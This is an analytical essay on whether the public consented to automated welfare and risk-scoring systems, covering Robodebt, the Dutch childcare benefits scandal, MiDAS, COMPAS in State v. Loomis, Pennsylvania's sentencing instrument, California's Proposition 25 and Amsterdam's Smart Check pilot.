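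Civil servants warned as early as August 2013 that full repayment was a severe penalty for parents who had not known the rules, and parents began writing to the social affairs minister that December. In August 2017, the National Ombudsman condemned the treatment of several hundred families in one investigation and recommended compensation. Weeks later, state secretary Eric Wiebes told parliament that there was no evidence of unnecessary suffering, an answer he later called idiotic. An internal memo had argued for compensation in March 2017, but parliament did not see the key parts until the inquiry in 2020. Questions from journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws helped change ministers' minds in 2019. The Council of State reversed its position that October, and the government ended the "all or nothing" approach in December.

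DutchNews (2021) reported that the whole cabinet resigned in January 2021, after the government had pledged at least €30,000 to each affected family. In February 2024, many parents were still waiting for effective compensation, and one couple was still fighting to bring their children home from foster care, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024).

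### MiDAS

From October 2013, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided whether unemployed people had claimed benefits fraudulently and set their penalties. FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016) reports that the state's technology department described the $47 million system as designed to run without human intervention. The state auditor found that MiDAS approved claims, paid them, then reversed the approvals and demanded the money back as if the claimants had lied.

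One cause was technical. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records that the Detroit Free Press obtained. They point to a data import fault that often left MiDAS accusing people without all the information it needed.

When the state reviewed the cases that the computer had decided alone, it found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong, as The Washington Times (2017) reported. The auditor had earlier found that only 8% of fraud findings survived an appeal, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The appeals figure alone would be weak evidence, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal. The state's review, which covered more than 20,000 cases, did not depend on who appealed and found a similar error rate. The agency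 then began to review about 28,000 more cases in which staff had some involvement, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), and the total came to about 40,000 people.

It is harder to say who approved MiDAS, or on what legal advice, because most of the public evidence comes from audits and journalism about how it performed. Michigan Public (2016) reported that Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, said running a fully automated system had violated federal law. Many of the accused could not raise that argument themselves. A second audit found that the agency had not given people adequate notice of the accusations, so they could not appeal in time.

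A local television station, FOX 17, investigated the false accusations in 2015, and the agency stopped computer-only fraud decisions that August, after 22 months. The first audit did not appear until the following February. Michigan agreed to reform the system in 2017 and settled a class action for $20 million in 2022, according to Bridge Michigan. That would be $500 each if shared equally among the 40,000 people whose cases the agency reviewed, but some innocent people had faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars. The state was still waiting to replace the software in December 2023, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues* (2023).

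### Two disputes that continue

The South African government set out its system in published regulations. The Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to people with no income and no other grant. Wits University explains that regulations in April 2022 restricted applications to the internet, authorised automated checks of bank accounts and government databases, and in many cases made the automated result final. The system checked whether money had entered the applicant's account, so a loan or cash held for a relative could count as income. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. This does not show how many people the system wrongly refused, but the government estimated that about 18.3 million people were in the grant's target group.

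The think tank Institute for Economic Justice and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the rules. In January 2025 the High Court ruled against the vetting and struck down several of the regulations, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. The Supreme Court of Appeal was due to hear the government's appeal on 25 August 2026.

A newer Australian dispute concerns the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people. Weisenberger (2026), in *Human v Algorithm. NDIS wrecking ball misses target*, argues that an overhaul of the scheme puts care under an algorithm's control, removes human judgement and will damage people's lives. This is a prediction, whereas the charges against Robodebt are now findings. The minister, Jenny McAllister, has defended another part of the overhaul, a panel of approved plan managers, by pointing to poor service,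 conflicts of interest and some wrongdoing among existing managers. Those are reasons to supervise plan managers, but they do not settle who should decide how much support a person gets. After Robodebt, the government would be sensible to publish the legal advice on any formula that sets budgets, and to say who can change a result that is plainly wrong for a particular person.

### What the software did, and what officials chose

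Robodebt's central error was to divide a person's annual income evenly across the year, which a clerk could also have done. Staff ran a manual version in 2015, and it too used the tax figures to raise a debt when nobody replied. The software also had faults, such as deleting income that people had already declared and counting an employer twice when its name was recorded in two different ways. But a flawless program would still have produced the false debt of $5,200 in the example, because the rule required it. Automation made it easy to apply the bad rule to hundreds of thousands of people, and removed the officer who might have noticed that someone had been out of work for six months.

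The Dutch model's treatment of foreign nationality as a sign of risk was a separate wrong. A second parliamentary inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), found that the use of data against fraud had violated rights to privacy and equal treatment, and that authorities had worsened the damage by sharing unsubstantiated risk scores. But a more accurate model would not have protected many of the parents. A model that found every missing signature would have subjected more families to the "all or nothing" rule, and officials stopped payments to whole groups without relying on a model. The inquiry blamed cabinet, parliament, the agencies and the courts, and warned that the underlying patterns remained.

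Of these cases, MiDAS comes closest to a software failure, because it accused people of fraud based on incomplete data. But somebody had still decided to let a computer find people guilty without anyone checking. In South Africa, the harm came largely from the definition of income. A human official who had to count every deposit as income would have refused the same applicants.

These distinctions affect what consent would have to cover. Even if the Dutch public had approved the risk model after a thorough explanation of its indicators, that approval would not have covered the rule that turned a small mistake into a debt of a year's allowance.

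### What the approvals were worth

None of the four systems met all the conditions for consent, though they failed in different places.

| | Informed | Voluntary | Specific | Revocable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Cabinet paper left out averaging | Recipients had to disprove the debt or pay it | Cabinet approved a measure that supposedly left income assessment unchanged | Continued for nearly three years after the press exposed it |
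| Dutch allowance | Parliament received late, incomplete and wrong answers | Many parents could not afford childcare without it | Parliament heard about longer waits, not the stopping of whole groups' payments | Continued for over two years after the Ombudsman's report |
| MiDAS | Accused people received poor notice | Claimants had lost their jobs | One system judged both eligibility and fraud | Computer-only decisions stopped after 22 months, but the software stayed |
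| South African grant | Government published the regulations | Applicants had no income and could apply only online | Regulations named the checks | A court struck the checks down, and the government appealed |

South Africa's approval was the most open and specific, but the High Court still held that it breached the constitution, which shows that a government can authorise a system openly without having the right to do so.

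In Australia and the Netherlands, the people who were supposed to decide for the public were badly informed, and welfare recipients knew even less. *The Digital Welfare State*, Kersing's study of Rotterdam, cites research which found that Dutch benefit recipients often do not know that their city is using their data, and that nobody invites them to help design the systems that use it.

To remedy this ignorance, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended attaching legal advice to proposals going to Cabinet, telling the public in plain language when a department automates decisions, and giving independent experts access to the rules and algorithms. The Australian Government's *Government response* accepted 56 recommendations, at least in principle. The Commission listed 57, and the extra one appears to be its unnumbered call to end automatic secrecy for Cabinet documents.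 That secrecy matters because outsiders able to compare the 2015 paper with the lawyers' advice could have seen that averaging was missing from the paper.

Better information would probably have stopped Robodebt. To make it lawful, Parliament would have had to retrospectively change the rules under which people had received their benefits, and the Royal Commission was certain that this would have met opposition in Parliament and from the public. In the Netherlands, members of parliament knew that their law had no hardship clause, and the 2024 inquiry found that they and journalists had helped drive the campaign against fraud. Given the political mood in 2013, even a fully informed Dutch parliament might have approved something almost as harsh, and the parents it would have harmed were far too few to outvote everyone else.

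## Who agreed to risk scores in bail and sentencing?

Criminal defendants are also too few to outvote everyone else, and they can lose their liberty. Many American courts set bail or choose a sentence with the help of a score that estimates a defendant's risk, usually of missing a court date or committing another crime. The online appendix to Stevenson and Doleac's (2023) research on Virginia lists Alabama, Idaho, Illinois, Nebraska and Oregon among the states that use some form of risk assessment at sentencing.

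Pennsylvania's risk score is a good one to examine because the state published how it was built. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019) describes how analysts checked the records of 131,055 people sentenced between 2004 and 2006 to see who was convicted of a new crime committed within three years. They then used regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant, to find which recorded facts predicted a new conviction. The seven predictors were age, gender, the number of earlier convictions, their type, the type of the current offence, whether there were several current convictions, and any juvenile record.

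Each fact earns points, and the total runs from 0 to 18. A total below 5 counts as low risk and 12 or more as high. Being male adds one point. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss 2023) reports that anyone under 21 gets 5 points for age and anyone over 49 gets none. So nobody under 21 can be classed as low risk, however minor the offence. Many people would regard youth as a reason for leniency, but the scoring implicitly counts it as a reason for harsher treatment.

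Like a score from DWP's fraud model, the total reflects what happened to other people with similar records.

### What Eric Loomis could not see

Wisconsin prosecutors linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting in 2013. He denied taking part and said he had only driven the car afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent, according to FindLaw's text of the judgment. Before sentencing, the court ordered a background report, which included scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool made by Northpointe. COMPAS scores the risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending, each from one to ten, according to Counsel Stack's *State v. Eric L. Loomis*. Loomis scored high on all three. The judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

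Loomis could see his scores and most of the information that went into them, but neither he nor the judge could see how COMPAS weighted that information, because Northpointe treated the method as a trade secret. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, since he could not check whether the scores were accurate, and that he was entitled to a sentence based on himself rather than on a group. He also objected that COMPAS considered gender.

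In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Eric Loomis. It reasoned that he could check his own answers and the public records behind the scores, that including gender made COMPAS more accurate, and that the judge had other, independent reasons for the sentence. Courts could still use COMPAS to help decide whether someone could safely serve a sentence in the community, but not to decide whether to imprison a person or for how long. That distinction is hard to maintain, because a judge who decides that a defendant is too risky for the community has more or less decided on prison.

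The court also required a written warning in every background report that contains COMPAS scores. The warning must tell judges that:

- Northpointe has kept secret how the tool weighs factors and determines scores;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have asked whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population;
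- its developers intended it for corrections officials' decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

The last warning is the most relevant to consent. Wisconsin's corrections department may have had permission to buy COMPAS for its own work, but courts had since begun using it in sentencing, a different decision with much higher stakes. The background report on Loomis had cautioned against using the scores to decide how severe a sentence should be.

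According to Cetient's *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote separately that judges who consider such a tool must explain their reasoning on the record. She also complained that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The court had refused Northpointe's request to submit a brief, so it approved the use of COMPAS without understanding how it worked, while telling other judges to be careful with it.

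### A choice that came with the product

The third warning refers to a dispute that had begun two months earlier. ProPublica had examined COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, and the court cited its investigation, according to Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016). Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Northpointe replied that the scores were fair because a given rating meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

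Both sides could be right about the numbers. In a hypothetical example with two groups of 1,000 people, 50% of the first group and 20% of the second will reoffend. A tool flags 60% of the future reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged (60%) | 300 | 120 |
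| Everyone flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged but will not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| People who will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 40% | 10% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, as Northpointe wanted. But among people who will never reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B, which is the kind of gap ProPublica objected to.

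Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that this follows from a simple identity. If p is the share of a group that reoffends, s the share of reoffenders the tool flags, and v the share of flagged people who reoffend, then the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged is

p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × s.

The rate of wrongful flags is 1 × 2/3 × 0.6, or 40%, for group A and 1/4 × 2/3 × 0.6, or 10%, for group B. When s and v are the same for both groups, only p can differ, so groups with different reoffending rates must have different rates of wrongful flags. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan independently proved a similar result for scores that give probabilities. The conflict disappears only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool predicts perfectly.

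Making the tool more accurate does not help unless it becomes perfect. Suppose a better tool wrongly flags only 10% of the non-reoffenders in group A, the same rate as in group B. It now flags 350 people in group A, of whom 300 (86%) reoffend. In group B, the share is still 60%. A judge who treats all flagged defendants alike will now be too harsh on group B relative to group A.

Each standard has decent arguments for it. A judge needs a score to mean the same thing for everyone. A person who would not have reoffended will care more about her chance of being wrongly flagged, and may reasonably ask why that chance should be higher because of what others in her group do. The reoffending rates are also in doubt, because they come from records of arrests and convictions, and a heavily policed group will have more of both for the same behaviour.

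No tool can satisfy both standards in these conditions, so somebody has to choose between them. Here the choice was built into the product, and Wisconsin's voters never considered it. The state's Supreme Court told judges that the dispute existed and left them to decide what to make of it.

### What judges do with a score

Defenders of risk scores usually say that the score only advises and a judge decides. The best evidence on this comes from Virginia, which introduced a score for nonviolent felonies statewide in 2002 to send the lowest-risk quarter of prison-bound drug and property offenders to other punishments. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines how sentences changed once judges had the scores.

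Judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores. But they also departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, which suggests that they had aims besides preventing reoffending. An earlier version of the paper found that they used the scores less over time. Stevenson and Doleac detected no improvement in public safety and no fall in imprisonment, the two benefits that would have justified the tool to the public, though they could have missed a small effect.

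Judges' discretion was better for some defendants than for others. Pruss, summarising the study, notes that following the tool strictly would have lengthened young people's sentences, and that judges prevented some of this by departing from it. But judges also sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score. And people scoring just above and just below the low-risk threshold received sharply different sentences, although a one-point difference is weak evidence about a person.

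Risk scores in bail have had similar results. Kentucky introduced a pretrial score to get more people released. Research that Pruss cites found that judges overrode its recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. As a result, racial disparities grew without an increase in total releases. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of pretrial hearings, found that judges cited scores selectively to justify punitive decisions, which also helped them handle heavy caseloads and public scrutiny.

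So having a judge make the final decision is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. It also complicates public consent, because the public would have to approve how judges use the scores, and nobody can learn that from the software alone. In Virginia, it took years of sentencing data to find out.

### Nineteen hearings in Pennsylvania

Pennsylvania consulted the public about its sentencing score more fully than any of the places above. In 2010 the legislature ordered the Commission on Sentencing, the state agency that writes sentencing guidelines, to adopt a risk assessment instrument. The stated goals were fairer sentences and fewer prisoners, according to WITF's *Almost 10 years in, Pa. commission struggles to agree on sentencing reforms* (2019). The commission published five proposals between April 2015 and July 2019. It held nineteen public hearings, according to the Harvard Civil Rights-Civil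 Liberties Law Review's *Pennsylvania's Proposed, Questionably Constitutional, Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019).

Pruss counts over 100 testimonies to the commission from 2017 to 2019, and they were overwhelmingly negative. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) called the instrument racist because it relied on criminal records in a state that imprisoned Black people at roughly nine times the rate of white people. Probation officers expected extra work without extra money. The state bar association's delegates voted unanimously against the proposal. Todd Stephens, a Republican legislator and the commission's vice-chair, defended it. He thought it inhumane to sentence people on their crime and record alone, without asking what was driving their behaviour. He said the state could not afford to assess everyone in depth, so it could use a score to identify those who most needed an in-depth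 assessment.

The law guaranteed a hearing to prosecutors, police chiefs, prison wardens, public defenders, judges and law professors, among others. People with convictions could be heard only as "any other interested person". Turnout was uneven too. The only person who testified at the Harrisburg hearing in August 2019 was a public defender who wanted the legislature to repeal the mandate.

A team of master's students at Carnegie Mellon University also did an outside review at the commission's request. They made four recommendations, and the commission accepted two. It dropped a separate scale for crimes against people, which produced too many false positives, and raised the high-risk threshold from 10 points to 12. It kept the high-risk category, although the students had found that 48% of high-risk predictions were wrong. It also kept gender as a factor. Women reoffended less often than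 men (26% against 35%), and removing the extra point for men would have raised the share of women rated high risk from 7.9% to 14%. Rachel López, a law professor on the commission, objected that the state constitution forbids distinctions based on gender.

In its reply to the students, the commission was unusually candid about how it chose its thresholds. It had originally set them one standard deviation above and below the average score, which put about 16% of offenders in each outer category. It liked this method because it avoided "the political/unsystematic process of picking and choosing cut points" according to the balance of false positives and false negatives. But the statistical rule also produces a balance between the two errors, without anyone having to defend it. Raising the threshold to 12 then cut the high-risk group to under 5%.

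The commission also defended the score's accuracy by saying that it correctly rated 77% of reoffenders as high risk, but the public would have learned almost nothing about the proposed instrument from that figure. It comes from a table that splits 45,852 people into two halves, whereas the final high-risk category was to hold about 4% of offenders. Four per cent of that sample is about 1,800 people, and 15,454 people in it reoffended, so the final category could have included at most 12% of them.

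Even so, the hearings changed a good deal. The commission switched from predicting arrests to predicting convictions after witnesses argued that arrests reflect racial profiling. It also stopped showing judges the score. If a defendant is rated low or high risk, the sentencing form now only recommends seeking "additional information", usually a background report. The ACLU of Pennsylvania still opposed the result but told its members that it was far better than the earlier versions. Removing the score also made the process less open in one respect. Loomis knew his score, but a defendant in Pennsylvania won't find one on the form, though the defendant can look up the formula, which Loomis did not know.

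The commission approved the instrument by 7 votes to 2 on 5 September 2019, according to CBS News' *New Risk-Analysis Approved For Use By Pennsylvania Judges* (2019). The two dissenters, legislators Joanna McClinton and Sharif Street, had bills to repeal the mandate. Senator Street (2019) says the 2010 law's author had denounced this version as likely to defeat its purpose.

The legislature could still have rejected the instrument by resolution. It did not, so under the rules the instrument took effect. This is much closer to Simmons's board meeting than to Hume's passenger, because the legislators had a clear question, a deadline and an easy way to say no. Their silence is fair evidence that they authorised the instrument. It is weak evidence of consent by the public, which could influence the design but had no way to refuse. The commission could not refuse either. Its staff told Pruss that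 they were legally bound to adopt something and that there had never been public support for it. Californians, by contrast, voted on their state's bail law in 2020.

### An instrument that judges ignored

The instrument took effect in July 2020 and appears to remain in force. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing continues to list it, and *42 Pa. Cons. Stat. § 2154.7* still contains the mandate as of 2026. Under the rules, courts "shall use" the instrument.

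Of the 15 criminal court judges Pruss interviewed in five counties, only two regularly consulted the instrument. Neither could remember a case in which it had affected a decision to order a background report. Five judges called it useless or worthless, and one phoned a supervisor during the interview to check that it existed. The sample is small, and only 17% of the judges she approached took part, but those who agreed were probably more interested in such tools than most. The commission's own analysis in 2021 found that judges ordered background reports no more often than before.

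Dislike of algorithms explains only part of this. Over half the judges supported risk assessment at some stage of a criminal case, and several wanted more data. But many found the reports that the instrument recommended unhelpful or already ordered them routinely, and the pandemic had disrupted the judges' training. The public's objections also contributed, because they had led to the removal of the parts of the instrument most likely to influence a judge. Pruss, who acknowledges having campaigned against such technology, concludes that the money would be better spent on measures such as abolishing cash bail.

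Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument methodology* requires a study of sentencing patterns and racial impact after the first year and a new validation every three years. The commission's *Reports and Publications* page lists one revalidation. But validation tests whether the score still predicts convictions, which it could do even if every judge ignored it. The rules have no provision for ending the instrument if it proves useless.

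Goldrosen and Strange (2025) conclude in *Legitimacy and Risk Assessment at Sentencing* that policymakers should engage thoughtfully with public input and be open about their methods. Pennsylvania did a fair amount of both. It would have gained more from asking people whether they wanted a score at all before the legislature passed the mandate in 2010. A "no" then would have saved nearly ten years of work on a tool that seems to have changed no sentences.

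### Places that have yet to decide

The Law Commission of Ontario, an independent agency that advises on law reform, published a consultation in April 2025 that included a paper on risk in bail, sentencing and recidivism. Its final report followed in October 2026, with 29 recommendations. Its *Project Overview* describes the project as the first comprehensive study of AI in Canada's criminal justice system. The commission can only advise, so any authorisation will have to come from governments and legislatures.

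In South Korea, judges are deciding for themselves. The Supreme Court adopted a Judicial AI Roadmap in December 2025 that includes improving the sentencing system and assessing the risk of reoffending. Choi and Oh (2026) reviewed Korean research on predicting court judgments and found no study written by lawyers and engineers together, and no legal study that had evaluated a Korean model. They also point out that defining what a model should predict is a legal decision, because predicting guilt, the applicable law and the sentence are different tasks.

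Choi and Oh want the court to settle access to data and build simple models that lawyers can follow before it deploys anything. That order would give Koreans a chance to examine a model and object to it before it affects anyone's sentence.

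## What happened when people were asked and said no?

In November 2020, Californians voted on a law that would have replaced cash bail with risk assessment. They rejected it, with 56.4% against, but every trial court in the state now uses risk scores. In Amsterdam, a council of benefit recipients and their advocates told the city in March 2022 to drop an algorithm that picked out benefit applications for investigation. The city tested it on real applicants in 2023 and dropped it only after the test went badly.

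Neither government had to stop, because California's binding vote did not settle whether courts could use scores, and the advice in Amsterdam, though plainly about the algorithm, was not binding.

### One vote on two questions

In California, each county's trial court sets bail, the amount a defendant must put up to be released before trial. In Los Angeles in 2020, bail was $20,000 for forgery and $250,000 for arson of a home, according to *Proposition 25* (2020), the Legislative Analyst's Office's official analysis for voters. A defendant without that much money can pay a bail agent a nonrefundable fee, typically up to 10% of the bail, to guarantee the full amount. Defendants who cannot afford the fee often wait in jail.

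The legislature passed Senate Bill 10 (SB 10) in 2018 to end this. Most people arrested for misdemeanours would have gone home within 12 hours without an assessment. Court staff would have assessed everyone else using a risk score. Staff would generally have had to release low-risk people without waiting for a judge. High-risk people would have stayed in jail at least until their first hearing, and each court would have made its own rules for medium-risk people.

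Voters could not have learned from the text of SB 10 which facts would count against them or where the risk thresholds would fall. Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 25, Replace Cash Bail with Risk Assessments Referendum (2020)* reproduces the text, which defines low, medium and high risk as a "minimal", "moderate" or "significant" level of risk. Each court would have picked its own scoring tool from a list approved by the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts.

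The ballot asked only whether SB 10 should take effect, although the law combined two changes that a voter might judge differently.

| | Courts use risk scores | Courts do not use risk scores |
|---|---|---|
| End cash bail | A "yes" vote | Not on offer |
| Keep cash bail | A "no" vote, in most counties | A "no" vote, in the other counties |

A "no" vote left scores in place because most courts and counties already used them. The Legislative Analyst's Office told voters about this existing use in the background section, but its short statement of what a "no" vote meant was that some people would continue to pay bail, and it didn't mention scores. A voter who wanted to end scoring could easily have believed that voting "no" would do so.

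Voters can reject a law even when most of them support each of its parts. In an invented electorate of 100 people, 30 want to end bail and approve of scores, 30 want to end bail but distrust scores, 30 want to keep bail but approve of scores, and 10 want to keep bail and distrust scores. If people vote "yes" only when they like both parts, the law loses by 70 to 30, although 60 people want to end bail and 60 approve of scores. The real result likewise doesn't show whether a majority supported or opposed scores.

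The legislature could have ended cash bail and introduced risk scores in separate laws, which would have let opponents challenge either one. Lawmakers had a reason to combine them in SB 10, since a court that stops taking money needs another way to decide whom to release. But California judges already had to consider the seriousness of the charge and the defendant's record and likelihood of returning to court, and they could do so without a score.

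The bail industry put the question on the ballot. Governor Jerry Brown signed SB 10 on 28 August 2018, and opponents filed for a referendum the next day. Ballotpedia quotes David Quintana, a lobbyist for bail agents: "You don't eliminate an industry and expect those people to go down quietly." The American Bail Coalition, a trade association, organised the campaign committee. The committee's ten largest donors were all bail bond businesses, their owners, or companies that served or insured them. The industry collected about $560 million in fees in 2018.

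Civil rights groups had to choose between a bail system that jailed people for being poor and scores that many of them thought were racially biased. California's three ACLU affiliates opposed SB 10 and wanted a new law that dealt with bias in the tools. But Abdi Soltani, who led the northern affiliate, said it would not side with bail businesses that were trying to protect their profits. The state conference of the NAACP did oppose the ballot measure, as did Human Rights Watch. The 56.4% who voted no included both their supporters and the bail agents' supporters.

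### How the scores spread anyway

All 58 trial courts in California now use pretrial risk tools, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Report to the Legislature* (2026). Thirty-seven counties use or are moving to the Public Safety Assessment, which needs only data available at booking and no interview. Local agencies produced 191,381 risk reports in the year to June 2025, excluding Los Angeles.

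The money came through the state budget. In 2019, while SB 10 was on hold until the referendum, the legislature gave the Judicial Council $75 million for two-year pilot projects on pretrial decisions, and the council chose 16 projects that August. The statewide programme that followed began its fourth year in July 2024, so its first must have begun in mid-2021, about eight months after the vote. The 2024 budget provided $70 million in ongoing funding, nearly all of which went to the trial courts, which mostly pay county probation departments to help run the programme.

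Courts could legally keep using risk scores because a "no" vote in a California referendum rejects the law in question and leaves everything else as it was. Banning the tools would have taken a different measure. Even without SB 10, courts could already consider various kinds of information about a defendant, including risk scores. A separate part of the penal code requires courts to validate the tools and be open about them.

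The state can also argue that its present programme differs from what voters rejected. Under SB 10, someone with a low score would usually have been released without a judge's involvement. Now a judge reads the score in a report with other information and then decides. Cash bail also remains in use, and in the counties that reported data it accounted for 82,389 releases in the year to June 2025, compared with 66,762 by judges who had reviewed a risk report.

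These points are fair, but they show only that legislators authorised the spending and that the vote did not forbid it. Nobody can say that Californians agreed to the scores, because the only time the state asked them about a law that relied on scores, they rejected it. Because the result was ambiguous, the obvious next step was to ask voters about scores separately before paying for them statewide.

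### A council that could only advise

Amsterdam put a much clearer question to a far smaller group. When a resident applies for social assistance, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit her home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city official's figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports did the reporting jointly.

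In 2019 the city began designing an algorithm called Smart Check to choose which applications to investigate. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find a higher share of real errors and save €2.4 million a year. The finished model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and was trained on 3,400 past investigations. The city chose a type of model whose workings people can follow, and left out gender and nationality.

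The city asked its Participation Council, up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, for advice on Smart Check. Staff presented its purpose, data and bias tests in autumn 2021 and met with the council twice more. In March 2022 the council replied that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It called the algorithm disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city's account on Openresearch.amsterdam lists other objections, including that the model treated age as a sign of risk and that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without democratic control.

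Few members of the public are briefed so thoroughly on a system before it affects anyone. Still, as at Pennsylvania's hearings, the objectors could change the design but not reject the system. The city treated their refusal as a request for improvements. It dropped age and some other variables and carried on, with approval from its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte.

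Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, later said that the Participation Council was never going to support Smart Check because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. He may be right, but there is little point in asking people if officials treat a refusal only as a sign that they were too emotional to be asked.

The first tests, in May 2022, confirmed some of the council's fears. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The city reweighted the past cases in the training data until that gap had nearly disappeared. It also tested its own caseworkers, which governments rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

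The elected city councillors heard about the project only in March 2023, a year after the Participation Council's letter and just before the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party councillor, told the journalists that the city was informing councillors about Smart Check, not asking them to vote on it. The city also stated as fact in its public Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, that the model chose applications better than staff did, although the pilot was supposed to test that.

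The application form told applicants about the Smart Check algorithm, and they could ask the city not to run their data through it. Nobody asked, according to *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* (Çapkurt, 2025), by a Leiden law lecturer who is also vice-chair of the Personal Data Commission. This offer came closer to individual consent than anything DWP gives its claimants. But it is unlikely that all the applicants were happy with Smart Check, since one member of the Participation Council recalled that everyone on the council was against it. Some applicants probably missed the option, and others may have feared that using it would look suspicious.

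### Two accounts of the pilot

The pilot ran from April to August 2023. The model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 of them, or 26%. Staff then worked through a six-question checklist for each flagged application before deciding whether to send it to an enforcement specialist.

The city and the journalists disagree about how well the model worked. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, it appears to have performed better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the test for bias was inconclusive. Çapkurt likewise writes that it selected applications more effectively than the manual process. But Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which explains the methodology behind the journalists' joint investigation, reports that more applications were investigated than before, while the share of investigations that found a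 problem barely changed.

If investigations increase and the share that find a problem stays the same, wrongful investigations must increase too. So the two sides cannot both be right about false positives unless they counted different things. They may have counted at different stages, since the staff checklist could have removed many of the model's mistakes before an investigation began. The comparison with the old process was also weak, because the model had fully replaced that process during the live test. Lighthouse's account of the model's performance is more convincing because Lighthouse published its code and the aggregate results that the city produced for it, though the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier figures.

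The model probably performed poorly because more than half of the past cases in its training data deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The model therefore predicted far more problems than there would be in practice, and the city's threshold score of 0.56 was probably too low. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would easily have fixed this.

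Bias was harder to fix. In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than foreigners, reversing the earlier nationality bias. The city had not checked how the model treated applicants with children, but Lighthouse did and found that correcting for nationality had made the model less fair to full-time parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that correcting for one group could leave others worse off in ways that would be hard to detect.

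The accounts of bias conflict less than they seem to, because a 22% gap can exist in the data and still be inconclusive evidence of bias. Suppose men and women applied in equal numbers and the model wrongly flagged 110 women and 90 men, or 13.9% of the women and 11.4% of the men. A model that treated both sexes alike would still produce a gap at least this large by chance in about one pilot in eight. A longer test could have settled the question, and de Koning's team wanted another 12 months.

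In early November 2023, De Zwart urged the city to stop the pilot. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended it because he could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. A city council committee received the final evaluation in February 2024 (Openresearch.amsterdam wrongly gives the date as February 2023, before the pilot had begun). On 17 April 2024, the full council agreed with the alderman.

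Çapkurt objects that nobody can rule out bias with certainty, and that the real question is how much bias, and what kind, is acceptable. The alderman's standard would also have required the city to stop using caseworkers, since nobody can rule out bias in their decisions either.

The city abandoned Smart Check 20 months after the Participation Council asked it to. The council's letter may have made that decision easier, but the city stopped because of what the pilot found. If the pilot had gone well, the city would probably have kept Smart Check despite the council's objections.

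### Should the people most affected have a veto?

Smart Check is good evidence for giving affected people the power to stop a system. The Participation Council recognised the danger of discrimination before the city's tests showed it. A binding refusal in March 2022 would have spared applicants the live test and saved the city part of the roughly €535,000 it estimates it spent. Amsterdam had about 35,000 welfare recipients at the end of 2024, so a majority of voters could ignore them with little consequence for themselves. When a group can only advise, officials choose which objections to act on. Amsterdam acted on the complaint about age but not on the objection to using such a system at all.

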